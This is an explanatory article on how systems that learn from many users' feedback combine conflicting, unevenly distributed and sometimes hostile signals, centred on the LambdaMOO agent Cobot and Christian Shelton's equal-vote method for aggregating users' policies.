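# Agents That Learn from Many Users at Once: How Deployed Systems Handled Conflicting and Hostile Feedback

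## What it means to learn from many users at once

Many computer systems change their behaviour in response to the people who use them. A film site adjusts its recommendations as viewers rate films, and a company may train the next version of a chatbot on users' ratings of the last one. When a system has one user, the designer mostly has to work out what that person wants. With thousands or millions of users, the designer also needs a rule for combining conflicting signals into one change in the system. Work on this problem draws on machine learning and on social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting and other ways to reach one decision from many preferences.

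Reinforcement learning is the usual framework for systems that learn from the results of their own behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard terms. An agent, the program that makes the decisions, observes the state of its environment, selects an action and receives a reward, a number that is higher when things have gone better. The environment then moves to a new state and the cycle repeats. The agent's policy is the rule that sets the probability of each action in each state, and the agent learns by changing its policy to increase the expected reward. For a chatbot, the state might be the conversation so far, the action the next reply, and the reward +1 for a thumbs-up and -1 for a thumbs-down. The reward in this framework is a single number, but *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning* (Shelton, 2000)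 points out that an agent with several users has several rewards, and that merging them into one can discard vital information and lead to wrong solutions.

### Where the reward comes from

Explicit feedback is a user's deliberate judgment of the system, such as a rating, a vote or a thumbs-up. Designers infer implicit feedback from what users do anyway, such as continuing to chat, rephrasing a request or accepting a suggestion. The distinction was already familiar in 1998, when *Empirical Analysis of Predictive Algorithms for Collaborative Filtering* (Breese, Heckerman and Kadie, 2013) first appeared and compared early recommender systems. Its example of explicit voting was GroupLens, which asked readers to score online news articles from one to five. The implicit votes came from browsing records and purchase histories.

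Explicit feedback is easier to interpret, but there is very little of it. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. Over nine weeks, the developers clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on 0.6% of about 36,000 turns. An automatic reading of the tone of their next message found approval or annoyance in about 8%, with annoyance roughly seven times as common as approval. These automatic labels are less reliable, though. They matched human ones in 75% of the cases the researchers checked, and a correct answer can still annoy a developer. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, trained chatbots on what users had objected to in logged conversations. The training helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

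Nobody can rate every reply that a chatbot might produce, so developers often train a reward model, which is a model that predicts how people would judge an output, and then use it to score other outputs. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the common recipe. People see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model assigns each reply a score *r*, and training adjusts the scores until they fit the choices as well as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula:

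P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(-(r(A) - r(B))))

The predicted chance that a person picks A is 50% when the two scores are equal and about 73% when A's score is one point higher. Reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to produce replies with high scores.

The formula suits raters who share one standard but sometimes make mistakes. If they hold different standards, Halpern and colleagues argue, fitting the scores also settles the disagreement, much as an election would. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, the scores rank the options by Borda count, even if nobody intended to hold a vote. Borda count is a voting rule that rewards an option for how often people prefer it to the alternatives, averaged over all the alternatives.

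Systems also differ in when they learn. A system that learns live changes while it is in use. In batch learning, developers collect the data first and release an updated version later. Gazi and colleagues note that the two can overlap, since an agent can keep learning live while staff analyse its earlier data. Live learning responds faster to both good and bad input, while batch learning gives people time to inspect the feedback before it affects anyone.

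### Parameters, stores and reading

When people say that a system "learned" something from its users, they may mean any of three things.

Learning from feedback may change a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. This can alter the system's behaviour towards everyone, including people who never gave any feedback.

Some systems learn by storing users' ratings or remarks and looking them up when needed. Breese and colleagues called a recommender algorithm "memory-based" if it goes back to the whole database of votes for each prediction, and "model-based" if it uses the database to estimate a model and predicts from that.

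Or the system may only have read the user's words while answering. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence, and complains. A modern language model can usually correct itself on the next turn because the complaint is now in the text it reads. Its parameters don't change, and developers typically discard the exchange. The paper's method uses such complaints to update the parameters. It runs the model again with the complaint included, compares how likely each piece of the original reply is with and without it, and adjusts the parameters to bring the model closer to the version that saw the complaint. After one model was trained on about 14,000 logged conversations, its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well chatbots respond to instructions, rose from 49.3%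 to 51.9%.

These differences determine how far bad feedback can spread and how hard it is to undo. Text that a model only read has no effect beyond the conversation. An abusive remark saved in a store can reach any user, but staff can delete it. Once training has spread the remark's influence across millions of parameters, there is usually no single thing to delete, and the practical remedy is to restore an earlier version or train again. A screenshot of a chatbot repeating an insult could come from any of these three cases. That includes screenshots of Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that users attacked in a coordinated way in March 2016.

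### Four difficulties

Honest users want different things. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two collections of human judgments in which several people had compared the same pair of chatbot replies. Excluding pairs on which nobody had a strong view, raters disagreed about which reply was better in 39% of one collection and 24% of the other. Mistakes explained only a minority of these disagreements. Length played a part in 38% and 44% of them, respectively. For example, one prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One reply was 356 words long and the other 53, and it is hard to call a preference for either one wrong.

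A simplified example shows what averaging does to such a disagreement. Suppose that half of all users rate every terse reply +1 and every long reply -1, and the other half do the reverse. Both styles then average ½ × (+1) + ½ × (-1) = 0. A system that learns only from the averages has no basis for choosing between them, and if it picks at random, every user dislikes about half of the replies they get. A medium-length reply that everyone rates +0.1 would have the highest average, although it is nobody's favourite. The zero averages for terse and long replies are also what the system would see if no one cared about length. Halpern and colleagues describe the same ambiguity in pairwise choices, where an indifferent population and an evenly split one can produce identical data if each person makes only one comparison. Under fairly mild assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to tell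 them apart.

Nearly half the users may almost never get the style they like if a slight majority prefers another. If 51% of users prefer terse replies, the Bradley–Terry formula gives terse replies a score lead of only 0.04. But the standard training objective multiplies the odds of each reply by e^(β × r), where r is the reply's score and β sets how strongly training favours high scores. With β at 100, that small lead makes a terse reply about 55 times as likely as a long one, if the two started level. The reward models that Zhang and colleagues tested did not keep such leads small. Their score gaps were similar on pairs that divided people and pairs where people agreed.

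If the system knows who is asking, it can easily satisfy conflicting preferences. The user's identity becomes part of the state, the policy gives each person the style they prefer, and everyone's rating is +1. This works for preferences such as the length of a private reply, but not when many people see the same output, or when a faction (a group of users whose feedback is consistent with one another's but conflicts with that of other groups) objects to what the system shows to others.

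Users also differ in how much they have at stake, but a choice between two options shows only which one a person prefers, not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training on their choices removes the information. In a hypothetical case where 80% of users lose one unit of benefit from seeing the information and 20% gain ten, showing it is worth an average of 1.2 units per user, yet four out of five users would still choose the response without it.

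Numerical ratings do not reliably supply the missing quantity, because people use the same scale differently. *How should we aggregate ratings?* (2024) gives the example of two film viewers, one who usually rates between 3 and 7 and another who gives half of all films a 9 and the other half a 10. A 9 is unusually high praise from the first viewer but the lower of the second viewer's two grades. According to *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022), one person may stay between 0 and 10 on a scale of 0 to 100 while another stays between 90 and 100. If they rate different replies, the generous rater's worst reply scores at least 80 points higher than the strict rater's best.

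Breese and colleagues describe a partial correction that subtracts each user's own average before combining the ratings. This accounts for some people rating more generously than others, but not for some spreading their scores more widely, and *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* questions whether the standard statistical adjustment for spread is reliable here. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018) discusses a more drastic approach that discards the scores and keeps only the order in which each person ranks the items. This largely removes the scale problem, but it also loses the information about intensity that the low-income students needed. No correction seems likely to avoid this trade-off entirely, because it is impossible to tell from the scores alone whether a person who uses extreme scores feels strongly or just rates that way.

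A few users supply most of the feedback. Kostakos (2009), in *Is the crowd's wisdom biased?*, analysed votes on Amazon's film pages and on BookCrossing, a book-sharing site. On both, more than half of the voters had voted only once, and on BookCrossing a very small share of users had cast most of the votes. Unlike everyone else, the most active users voted mostly on obscure titles. Chatbots have a similar problem. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, cautions that people who click the thumbs buttons are self-selected and may respond mainly to very good and very bad replies. A survey in *Constraining Participation* (2024) suggests that ChatGPT's feedback features appeal more to frequent users and to people who know something about AI or data science.

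If one user submits 100 ratings and 50 others submit one each, the first user has two thirds of the weight in an average. Giving each user equal weight would fix that, but it would give anyone who wants more influence a reason to create extra accounts.

Some users are hostile. Trolls deliberately give misleading or abusive input, and some people create false profiles, which are accounts used to feed a system dishonest ratings. In coordinated manipulation, several accounts work together to move the system in a chosen direction. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) simulated the damage with a small program that learned from users' labels to recognise unsafe remarks. The program made errors on 4% of test items when all users were honest, and on 31% when half were trolls who mislabelled most of their examples. The training set had only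 about 200 remarks, so the figures illustrate the danger but are a less reliable measure of its size in a large system. Trolls may also do harm indirectly, by driving other people away. The Max Planck Society's *Online discussions* describes a four-week experiment with 520 people on Reddit, in which participants who found a discussion toxic or disrespectful tended to stay silent.

Hostility is not always easy to define, because sincere users can also gain by misreporting what they want. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that Borda count has this weakness. Suppose five users rank three styles of reply, and a style gets two points for each first choice, one for each second choice and none for each last choice. Three users rank the styles medium, terse, long, and the other two rank them terse, medium, long. Medium wins by 8 points to 7. If the two users who prefer terse replies falsely rank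 medium last, medium falls to 6 points and terse, the style they really do want, wins with 7.

### Aggregation and gating

Designers handle these difficulties mainly through aggregation and gating. Aggregation is the rule that turns many users' signals into one change in the system. Examples include an average, a majority vote, a Borda count, a weighted sum in which some signals count for more than others, and bridging, which gives credit to content that wins approval from people who usually disagree. Gating is any check on which signals, users or updates may affect the system at all, such as a limit on ratings per account or a test that a new version must pass before release. User-level filtering, which bases trust in a piece of feedback on everything its author has contributed, can also serve as a gate.

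In practice, a gate meant to keep out trolls often cannot distinguish them from users who honestly disagree, whose differences aggregation is supposed to settle. A filter that rejects unusual feedback will catch some trolls, but also the low-income student who keeps asking about grants. Dataset builders make similar choices even when they don't have trolls in mind. Zhang and colleagues point out that the original release of HelpSteer2, one of their two collections, left out the samples on which raters disagreed most. A loose gate lets more hostile feedback reach the aggregation rule, and a determined group can easily skew a plain average.

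The following cases combine the two instruments in different ways. The first is Cobot, an agent trained by the residents of LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world.

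## Cobot, an agent trained by the residents of LambdaMOO

LambdaMOO is a MUD, or multi-user dungeon, a type of online world that grew out of text-based role-playing games. Pavel Curtis founded it at the research centre Xerox PARC in 1990. In *Mudding*, Curtis defines a MUD as a virtual reality with a text-only interface that many people can enter over a network and extend. LambdaMOO takes the form of a mansion. Each room is also a chat channel, so people see what others in the same room say and do. Besides talking, they can type commands called verbs. If a resident types "comfort buster", everyone in the room reads that she is comforting Buster. Residents wrote most of these verbs and built the rooms and the objects in them. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2000) reports that the database held about 118,000 objects and 5,158 active accounts.

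The Living Room, one of the mansion's central public places, usually had between five and twenty people in it, and something happened there about every eleven seconds. Many of the regulars had known one another for years. There were often newcomers as well, because guests tended to arrive in the Linen Closet next door. Anything an agent said aloud reached everyone in the room at once.

### Agents before Cobot

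MUD users already knew programs that behaved like characters. The most famous was Julia, which Michael Mauldin of Carnegie Mellon University had been running on other MUDs since 1990. *What's An Agent, Anyway?* (Foner, 1993) studied how players dealt with it. Julia explored the maze of rooms, gave directions from the map it had built, and quoted things that players had said. It also passed on messages to people who were offline, and at one point was holding 144 messages for 98 players. Its conversation was much simpler than it looked. For example, if a remark contained "are", "you" and "robot" in that order, Julia chose one of a few prepared replies more or less at random.

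Julia remembered a lot about its users, but they could not teach it to behave better. One man spent 13 days trying to seduce it. Mauldin did not adjust the program's responses during that time, and the man eventually complained to other players that Julia kept saying the same things. Julia came closest to using feedback in how it treated troublemakers. It ignored players who had attacked it, sometimes for days, unless they paid it about a hundred of the MUD's pennies. This was a gate in the sense used in the previous section.

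LambdaMOO also had programs other than Cobot. The Cockatoo, a virtual bird, occasionally repeated something it had recently overheard. Isbell and colleagues found that most of the actions people directed at the bird were uses of its "gag" verb, which silenced it. The Markov chainer used the conversation in a room to build a Markov model, a statistical record of which words tend to follow which. It arguably learned from users, but it learned how they talked, not what they thought of it.

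### From silent object to imitator

Charles Isbell and colleagues at AT&T Labs built Cobot. Isbell first spent several months in LambdaMOO as a character named HFh, making friends, learning the etiquette and raising the idea of such an agent. Cobot arrived in September 1999, running on computers outside LambdaMOO and logging in as an ordinary user. At first it stayed in the Living Room and answered one or two questions about why it was there. Residents directed only about three of every 1,000 events in the room at it.

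Cobot recorded which verbs each resident used, which verbs others used on them, and what each pair of residents did to each other. After a month the researchers let residents ask about these statistics. The share of events directed at Cobot then rose to more than 50 per 1,000, over twice that of the next most popular character in the room.

Residents could ask Cobot who interacted with them most, or who behaved like them. Cobot measured the similarity between two people by treating each person's verb counts as a vector and taking the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Suppose one resident has hugged people three times and poked them four times, while another has hugged four times and poked three times. The cosine is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 24/25, so Cobot would report a similarity of 96%. Common verbs can dominate this measure. HFh and a resident named Buster were 95.9% similar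 overall, but only 58.3% similar when Cobot left out the common verbs for speaking.

The researchers then made Cobot able to converse. At first it gave prepared replies to common remarks. When residents began to recognise these, the researchers added sentences from long documents, and Cobot picked ones that shared words with whatever someone had just said to it. The first document was the manifesto of the Unabomber, the American terrorist Theodore Kaczynski. Interest in Cobot rose steeply, and one resident complained that HFh was turning it into a communist. The researchers had chosen the text without involving the residents, partly because they wanted some of Cobot's remarks to be controversial.

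Cobot did learn from residents when it began to imitate them. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006), a longer account under the same title, explains that when someone hugged Cobot, it looked at how others had responded to hugs from that person. If it had never seen such a hug, it used the responses to people whom others treated similarly. It mattered a great deal who the person was. Some residents used the popular verb "zap", which gave the target a shock of static electricity, as a friendly greeting, and others used it to show extreme displeasure. With a single dictionary of verbs, Cobot would have misread one group or the other.

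### Popularity and its side effects

Cobot's statistics soon changed the behaviour they measured. A resident named Gabaldon learned that Sparklebug was seventh on his list of playmates while he was only nineteenth on hers, and said he could no longer play with her so much. Another, Spitboy, used the similarity scores to find people to talk to. Isbell and colleagues liked this and added features to encourage it, including the rankings. They had not expected residents to compete to be the "most hugged" or to rise on Cobot's own list of playmates, which ranked people by how much they interacted with it. Sparklebug boasted that she had worked very hard to beat HFh, Cobot's creator.

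All this made the Living Room noisier. Some residents complained of more spam, which in LambdaMOO meant excessive unwanted text, and others said that Cobot had "irreparably changed" the room. Several had raised questions about privacy early in the project, both jokingly and seriously. Some female characters said that Cobot was attracting more young men, although Isbell and colleagues could not tell whether there were more of them or whether Cobot was the reason.

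The researchers responded with several controls. Cobot recorded only what happened in its presence and did not repeat conversations word for word. It generally let people ask only about themselves, and it whispered the answer unless they asked for it aloud. People could also use an opt-out verb to be left out of Cobot's statistical models, but Cobot could still see them and reply if they spoke to it.

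Residents also expected to be able to quiet a machine. LambdaMOO's own gag command hid an object's text only from the person who used it. Cobot's "silence" verb let a single resident stop it from speaking aloud to anyone for a random length of time, though it could still whisper.

None of this stopped people from deliberately making noise with Cobot, for example by querying it aloud again and again. As the strongest control, the researchers and certain trusted regulars could order Cobot to ignore a particular player. It then refused to interact with that player, except for an occasional reminder that it was ignoring them. Julia had shunned its attackers automatically, whereas people decided whom Cobot ignored. This made it easier to take context into account, but it also made the system depend partly on the regulars' judgment. Isbell and colleagues thought these measures were the minimum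 necessary. However, the measures were aimed at noise, and the researchers describe no attempt to mislead Cobot with dishonest rewards, so there is little evidence of how well they would have worked against one.

### The experiment of 2000

So far Cobot had mostly waited for someone to address it. The researchers wanted it to act on its own initiative, but thought any rules they wrote for when to speak would be inaccurate and soon out of date, so they decided to let residents train it by reinforcement learning. *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000) describes a trial in a private room, where the researchers and a few friendly residents tested the software on a separate agent. They used the trial partly to set how often the agent would speak, because residents had little patience with machines that talked too much.

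Cobot could choose among nine actions. Two of them were versions of the roll call, a word game. If someone said she was tired of hearing about Monica Lewinsky, another resident might announce "TIRED OF LEWINSKY ROLL CALL", and everyone who agreed would join in.

| Type of action | Number | What Cobot did |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | 1 | Said nothing until its next turn |
| Topic starter | 4 | Said it wanted to discuss sports, said it wanted to discuss politics, or quoted a sentence from the sports or politics pages of the *Boston Globe* |
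| Roll call | 2 | Started a roll call with a noun, or with a verb phrase, from recent conversation |
| Social commentary | 1 | Remarked on the mood of the room, for example that it was quiet |
| Introduction | 1 | Introduced two people it had never seen interact |

A single action could produce many different sentences, because the newspaper and the conversation kept changing, and the learning system did not distinguish between those sentences. If a resident rewarded a funny roll call, her reward counted in favor of all roll calls of that type, funny or not.

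Anyone could use the verbs "reward" and "punish" on Cobot at any time. Cobot credited the feedback to its most recent chosen action, and the learning algorithm passed some of the credit back to earlier ones. Feedback sometimes went to the wrong action, because Cobot still answered questions and returned hugs as before, and these didn't count as chosen actions. A resident who rewarded a witty reply might unknowingly be rewarding the roll call Cobot had started two minutes earlier.

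Cobot also treated some of LambdaMOO's ordinary verbs as feedback. A hug counted as a reward and a spank as a punishment, but each had a smaller numerical effect than the dedicated verbs. Isbell and colleagues call these signals implicit. They are a mixed case under the definitions in the previous section, because a spank might be a deliberate judgment of Cobot, a joke, or a particular resident's way of saying hello. The lower weight was a sensible precaution, but it was the same for everyone, even though Cobot's imitation had shown that people used the same verb to mean different things. Residents also competed for rank on Cobot's list of playmates, and hugging it was one way to climb, so some of the hugs it treated as praise may have been attempts to beat HFh.

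For each resident, Cobot kept a separate policy and a separate description of the situation, and it mixed the policies of whoever was present when it chose an action. The description contained several groups of features:

- four numbers about the resident's social situation, namely how active they were, how much activity others directed at them, and what shares of the people present were among their ten closest playmates or counted them among theirs;
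- the recent use of eight groups of verbs, such as one that included "grin" and "smile", as a rough measure of mood;
- the rate at which the people present, and Cobot itself, were producing events;
- the room that Cobot was in;
- whether there had been a roll call recently, and whether Cobot had already used the text it had saved for the next one;
- a "bias" feature, which was always on when the resident was present.

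Each feature had nine weights, one for each action. When a feature was active, a positive weight made the action more likely and a negative weight made it less likely. All the weights started at zero, so Cobot began with no preference among the actions.

### What Cobot learned

The public experiment ran from 10 May to 10 October 2000. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues report in *Cobot* that the agent took 63,123 actions, about one every three and a half minutes. Only 3,171 of them, or 5%, drew a reward or punishment. Some of the others were choices to stay silent, which gave people nothing to react to. Still, Cobot received feedback on only about 20 actions a day, even though it had become the most popular character in the room.

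Of the 254 people who gave feedback, 218 responded to 20 actions or fewer, and 15 responded to 50 or more. One resident, whom the researchers call User M, responded to 594 actions, nearly a fifth of the total. User S, another of the most dedicated trainers, responded to only 69 but gave stronger feedback. Residents could reward or punish the same action repeatedly, and the strength of S's feedback averaged about 1.5 units per action, compared with 1.0 for M.

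For the great majority of residents, Cobot learned almost nothing. Their policies stayed close to uniform, which means that each of the nine actions kept a probability of about 1/9, or 0.11. The researchers measured how far a policy had moved from this with entropy:

H = −Σ p × ln(p)

Here p is the probability of an action and the sum runs over all nine. Entropy is 0 if the agent always does the same thing, and about 2.2 if it is equally likely to choose any of the nine. User M's policy had an entropy of 0.03, and the two kinds of roll call had a combined probability of 0.99. An even split between them would have given an entropy of about 0.69, so one kind must have had nearly all of that probability. User S preferred social commentary, which had a probability of 0.38 in a policy with an entropy of 1.93. That is close to the highest entropy possible with 0.38 on one action, so the rest must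 have been spread fairly evenly over the other eight.

Two comparisons support the claim that Cobot had learned these tastes. First, Isbell and colleagues ranked the nine actions by how well User M had rewarded them and by their probability in M's policy, and the two rankings agreed almost perfectly. This is the weaker test because Cobot had learned the policy from those same rewards, so the agreement shows that the algorithm worked but not that M liked the result. The second comparison was between Cobot's behaviour when M was in the room and its behaviour overall. Cobot's choices shifted strongly towards M's preferences when M was there and became more uniform again when M left. The researchers found the same pattern for S, and anyone in the Living Room could have seen the difference.

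A few residents seemed to prefer different actions in different circumstances. To find them, the researchers looked at the angle between the weights of the bias feature and those of another feature. The bias feature's nine weights represent what a resident likes in general. If the other feature's weights point in the same direction, that feature only strengthens the general preference, while a large angle means that it shifts the resident's preference towards other actions.

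User O had the largest angle, 40 degrees, for features that track roll calls. O especially disliked roll calls when there had already been several or when Cobot kept repeating the same one. O also cared about the pace of activity (27 to 33 degrees). User C cared mainly about whether other people had recently started roll calls (34 degrees), as happened when the whole room was trading jokes in this form. User P cared mainly about which room Cobot was in (22 degrees). P had followed Cobot to its home in the mansion, where it was usually alone and acted more often, and had trained it there.

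The case of User B is much less convincing. The relevant feature measured whether people who usually directed their activity at B were present, and Isbell and colleagues speculate that B ignored Cobot when he was with friends. But the angle was only 10 degrees, the cut-off for including a feature at all. The researchers say their own observations of these residents, which they describe as anecdotal, fitted what Cobot had learned.

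Even this small group had conflicting preferences. M's policy called for a roll call at almost every opportunity, but O objected to repeated roll calls, so Cobot could not please both when they were in the Living Room together.

### Why the average reward fell

Researchers usually judge a reinforcement learning agent by its average reward, which should rise as the agent learns. Cobot's average reward fell, even for Users M and S, whose tastes it had learned best.

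The researchers plotted the average in two ways. One version subtracted punishments from rewards, and the other added them together. Suppose, for example, that 100 actions earn eight rewards and two punishments of equal strength. The signed average is 0.06 and the unsigned average is 0.10. If residents become dissatisfied and give five of each, the signed average falls to 0 but the unsigned one stays at 0.10. If they only become quieter, and give four rewards and one punishment, both averages fall by half. Both of Cobot's averages fell, which rules out the possibility that residents gave as much feedback as before but switched from praise to punishment.

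According to the graph's caption, the horizontal axis counts only actions that received feedback, but the axis runs to about 60,000, which fits the total number of actions and not the 3,171 that received feedback. The curves therefore seem to show feedback becoming rarer. Each point is also an average of all the data since launch, so a burst of feedback from curious users at the start could produce a long decline even if the rate had levelled off after the first few weeks.

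Isbell and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that people's tastes changed. Residents valued novelty, and something that delighted them when it was new could later annoy them. The researchers base this on their own experience as users and on the fate of other objects in LambdaMOO, and they admit that it is hard to quantify. They planned to add actions to keep Cobot "fresh and interesting". The explanation is quite plausible, but annoyed residents should have punished Cobot more, and the fall in total feedback gives no sign of a large increase in punishments. If boredom was the cause, it must mostly have made residents stop responding.

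The second explanation is that satisfied people stop giving feedback. Once Cobot behaved as a resident wished, the resident had no reason to keep rewarding it or to punish the occasional mistake. The researchers consider Users M and S strong evidence for this, because both had clear preferences, Cobot learned them, and both gave less feedback over time.

This evidence is weak. M and S could have given less feedback because they were satisfied, but they could also have grown tired of training Cobot or spent less time in the Living Room. The researchers do not report how often the two were present over the five months, and nobody seems to have asked them why they gave less feedback. Satisfaction is also an unlikely reason for most of the other residents to have stopped giving feedback, since Cobot's policies for them were still nearly uniform at the end and it had probably not learned what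 they wanted.

A third explanation seems more likely for those people: they lost interest because they could not see their training having an effect. The researchers had worried about this when they designed the system, and they expected it to happen quickly. Someone who gave ten rewards in a crowded room, to an agent also trying to satisfy a dozen other people, would probably have seen very little effect.

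The researchers' main conclusion, that average reward was a poor measure of Cobot's success, holds under any of these explanations. A resident who gives no feedback might be content, bored or absent, and average reward doesn't distinguish these cases. The researchers could have distinguished them, at least for User M, by having Cobot go back to choosing its actions uniformly at random on a few randomly selected days when M was in the room. A satisfied M should have noticed the missing roll calls and started rewarding and punishing Cobot again, while an M who had lost interest would probably have stayed quiet.

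## How Cobot's designers combined conflicting rewards

Isbell and colleagues kept a separate policy for each resident and mixed the policies of whoever was present. They had three reasons for doing this instead of training a single policy on everybody's rewards.

Residents had different tastes, so Cobot had to take account of who was there. If a single policy had treated each resident's presence as another feature of the situation, the algorithm would have had to learn how much these features mattered.

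Feedback was also too scarce to learn about every combination of residents who might be present, since about 250 residents allow 2^250 combinations. Keeping the policies separate made each learning problem much smaller, so a resident's training could have a visible effect sooner.

Finally, the researchers expected a few people to do most of the training and did not want them to dominate. User M turned out to be one of those few. If Cobot had used one policy for everyone, M's preference for roll calls could have affected what it did even when M was logged out.

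For the details of the mixing, the Cobot papers refer to a method that one of their co-authors, Christian Shelton, published separately.

### Rewards without a common unit

Shelton imagines a home entertainment system that picks television programmes for whoever is in the room. Each resident rewards it by turning a dial, and one habitually turns the dial twice as far as another. That person should not get twice as much control, but would if the system added up the rewards.

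*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) describes the same difficulty in general terms. Doubling all of one person's rewards does not change which policy is best for that person, but it can change which policy has the highest total reward across everyone.

Rewards from the same person are easier to compare than rewards from different people. If a resident gave more reward on average under one policy than under another, they presumably preferred the first. Shelton's method uses these comparisons to estimate what each person wants, then gives everyone an equal vote.

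### Equal votes

Users do not cast the votes themselves. The program computes them, and the agent's policy is their weighted average:

π(x,a) = Σ_s α_s(x) × v_s(x,a) / Σ_s α_s(x)

Here π(x,a) is the probability of action a in situation x, and the sums run over the users who are present. User s's vote for the action is v_s(x,a), and α_s(x) is the effort the user puts into that situation. Each user's votes in a situation add up to 1, and so do the user's efforts across all situations. Users can therefore concentrate their influence on the situations they care about most, but cannot increase their total influence by giving larger rewards.

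Suppose there is only one situation, so effort makes no difference. Ann wants only action 1 and votes (1, 0). Ben wants an even mix of actions 1 and 2. If he voted (0.5, 0.5), action 1 would have a probability of 0.75, which is more than he wants. He can get the mix he wants by voting (0, 1), which makes the policy (0.5, 0.5).

Ben's vote makes sense only as a way to offset Ann's. If the program had stored it as his preference, the agent would choose action 2 every time once Ann left the room. Shelton's program therefore stores an estimate of what each person wants and recalculates the votes when someone arrives or leaves.

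### Estimating what each person wants

To make these estimates, the agent follows many different policies for a while each and records the average reward, or return, that it gets from each user. Some of the policies are random, so that it tries a wide enough range. The program then looks for the ideal policy that best explains each user's returns, using this formula:

R_s ≈ b_s − c_s × Σ_x β_s(x) × Σ_a p_s(x,a) × ln(p_s(x,a) / π(x,a))

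R_s is the return from user s, p_s is the user's ideal policy, and β_s(x) is how important situation x is to that user. The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the agent's policy is from the ideal one and is 0 when the two match. For someone like Ben, who wants an even mix of two actions, a 90–10 split gives a divergence of 0.51. The formula is based on the assumption that people give less reward the further the agent strays from what they want, especially in situations that matter to them.

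The constants b_s and c_s account for how generously each person gives rewards. If Ann doubles all her rewards, both constants double and her estimated ideal policy stays the same. The constants play no part in the voting, so doubling her rewards gives her no extra influence.

Shelton also wanted the method to handle users who gave rewards less regularly, such as those who gave almost the same high reward to everything above a certain standard. Two constants cannot fully correct for that, so the estimated ideal policy may be wrong. Alamdari and colleagues avoid the problem by using only how each person would rank the possible policies. In their version of Borda count, a policy's score from one person is the share of all possible policies that the person ranks below it. But the best policy under such rules can be very hard to compute.

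*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) describes a more recent method that trains on people's choices between pairs of options. It replaces each user's raw scores with the predicted probability that the user prefers one option to another, so everyone's scores lie between 0 and 1.

### Votes at equilibrium

Once the program has estimated everyone's ideal policy, it sets the votes at a Nash equilibrium, where no user can do better by changing only their own vote. It starts with everyone voting for their ideal policy, then works out each user's best vote given the others' current votes, replaces all the votes at once, and repeats until they settle. If the changes start to grow, the program moves the votes only halfway to keep them from swinging back and forth.

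Suppose ten users are present and the agent has nine actions. Ann always wants action A, and the other nine users want an even mix. If everyone voted for their ideal policy, the probability of A would be (1 + 9 × 1/9) / 10 = 0.20, almost twice what the nine want. At equilibrium, each of the nine lowers their vote for A from 1/9 to 1/81 and spreads the difference over the other eight actions. The probability of A is then (1 + 9 × 1/81) / 10 = 1/9, or about 0.11. The nine get the even mix they want, just as they would if Ann were absent.

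This seems reasonable if the nine really do want variety. But Cobot's policies were also nearly even for residents who had given too little feedback to show a preference. If a program treats an unknown preference as a preference for an even mix, people who don't care can cancel out the wishes of someone who does.

### Two simulations

Shelton tested the method on two small simulated problems. In one, an agent picks up cargo at a loading point and delivers it to three recipients, each of whom gives a reward of 1 per delivery. From a central junction, the agent can go to the loading point or to any recipient. It cannot tell whether it is carrying cargo and doesn't remember where it has been, so it has to choose at random.

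The program correctly estimated that each recipient wanted the agent to split its trips evenly between the loading point and that recipient. At equilibrium, the recipients voted mainly for their own deliveries, and the agent went to all four places about equally often. When Shelton removed one recipient, the votes and the policy changed without further training.

An agent trained on the sum of the rewards could serve one recipient and ignore the other two, because the total number of deliveries depends on how often the agent loads, not on who gets the cargo.

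However, the equilibrium leaves all three recipients worse off than they need to be. A recipient gets a delivery when the agent goes to the loading point and then straight to that recipient. At equilibrium, the agent goes to each of the four destinations 1/4 of the time, so this happens on 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 of trips. If the recipients had all voted for their ideal policies, the agent would have gone to the loading point half the time and to each recipient 1/6 of the time. Each recipient would then have received a delivery on 1/12 of trips, a third more than at equilibrium. Loading benefits every recipient, so each has a reason to let the others vote for it. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, note that Nash equilibria in general are not guaranteed to avoid this kind of waste.

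Shelton's other problem was a corridor with a one-way door at each end. Suppose Ann rewards the agent for going through the left door and Ben for going through the right one. After going through either door, the agent has to circle back to the middle before it can go through a door again. Shelton's program put most of both users' effort into the middle, where the choice of direction matters most. Once the agent had turned left, Ben had little interest in what it did, so a small effort from Ann was enough to keep it moving. The agent therefore picked a direction at random in the middle and quickly completed that loop.

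Averaging the two ideal policies would work much worse, because Ann's and Ben's wishes would cancel out along the whole corridor and the agent would mostly wander near the middle. Adding up the rewards also fails, because ten trips through the left door are worth as much as five through each door. The agent can therefore settle on one loop and never do anything for the other user.

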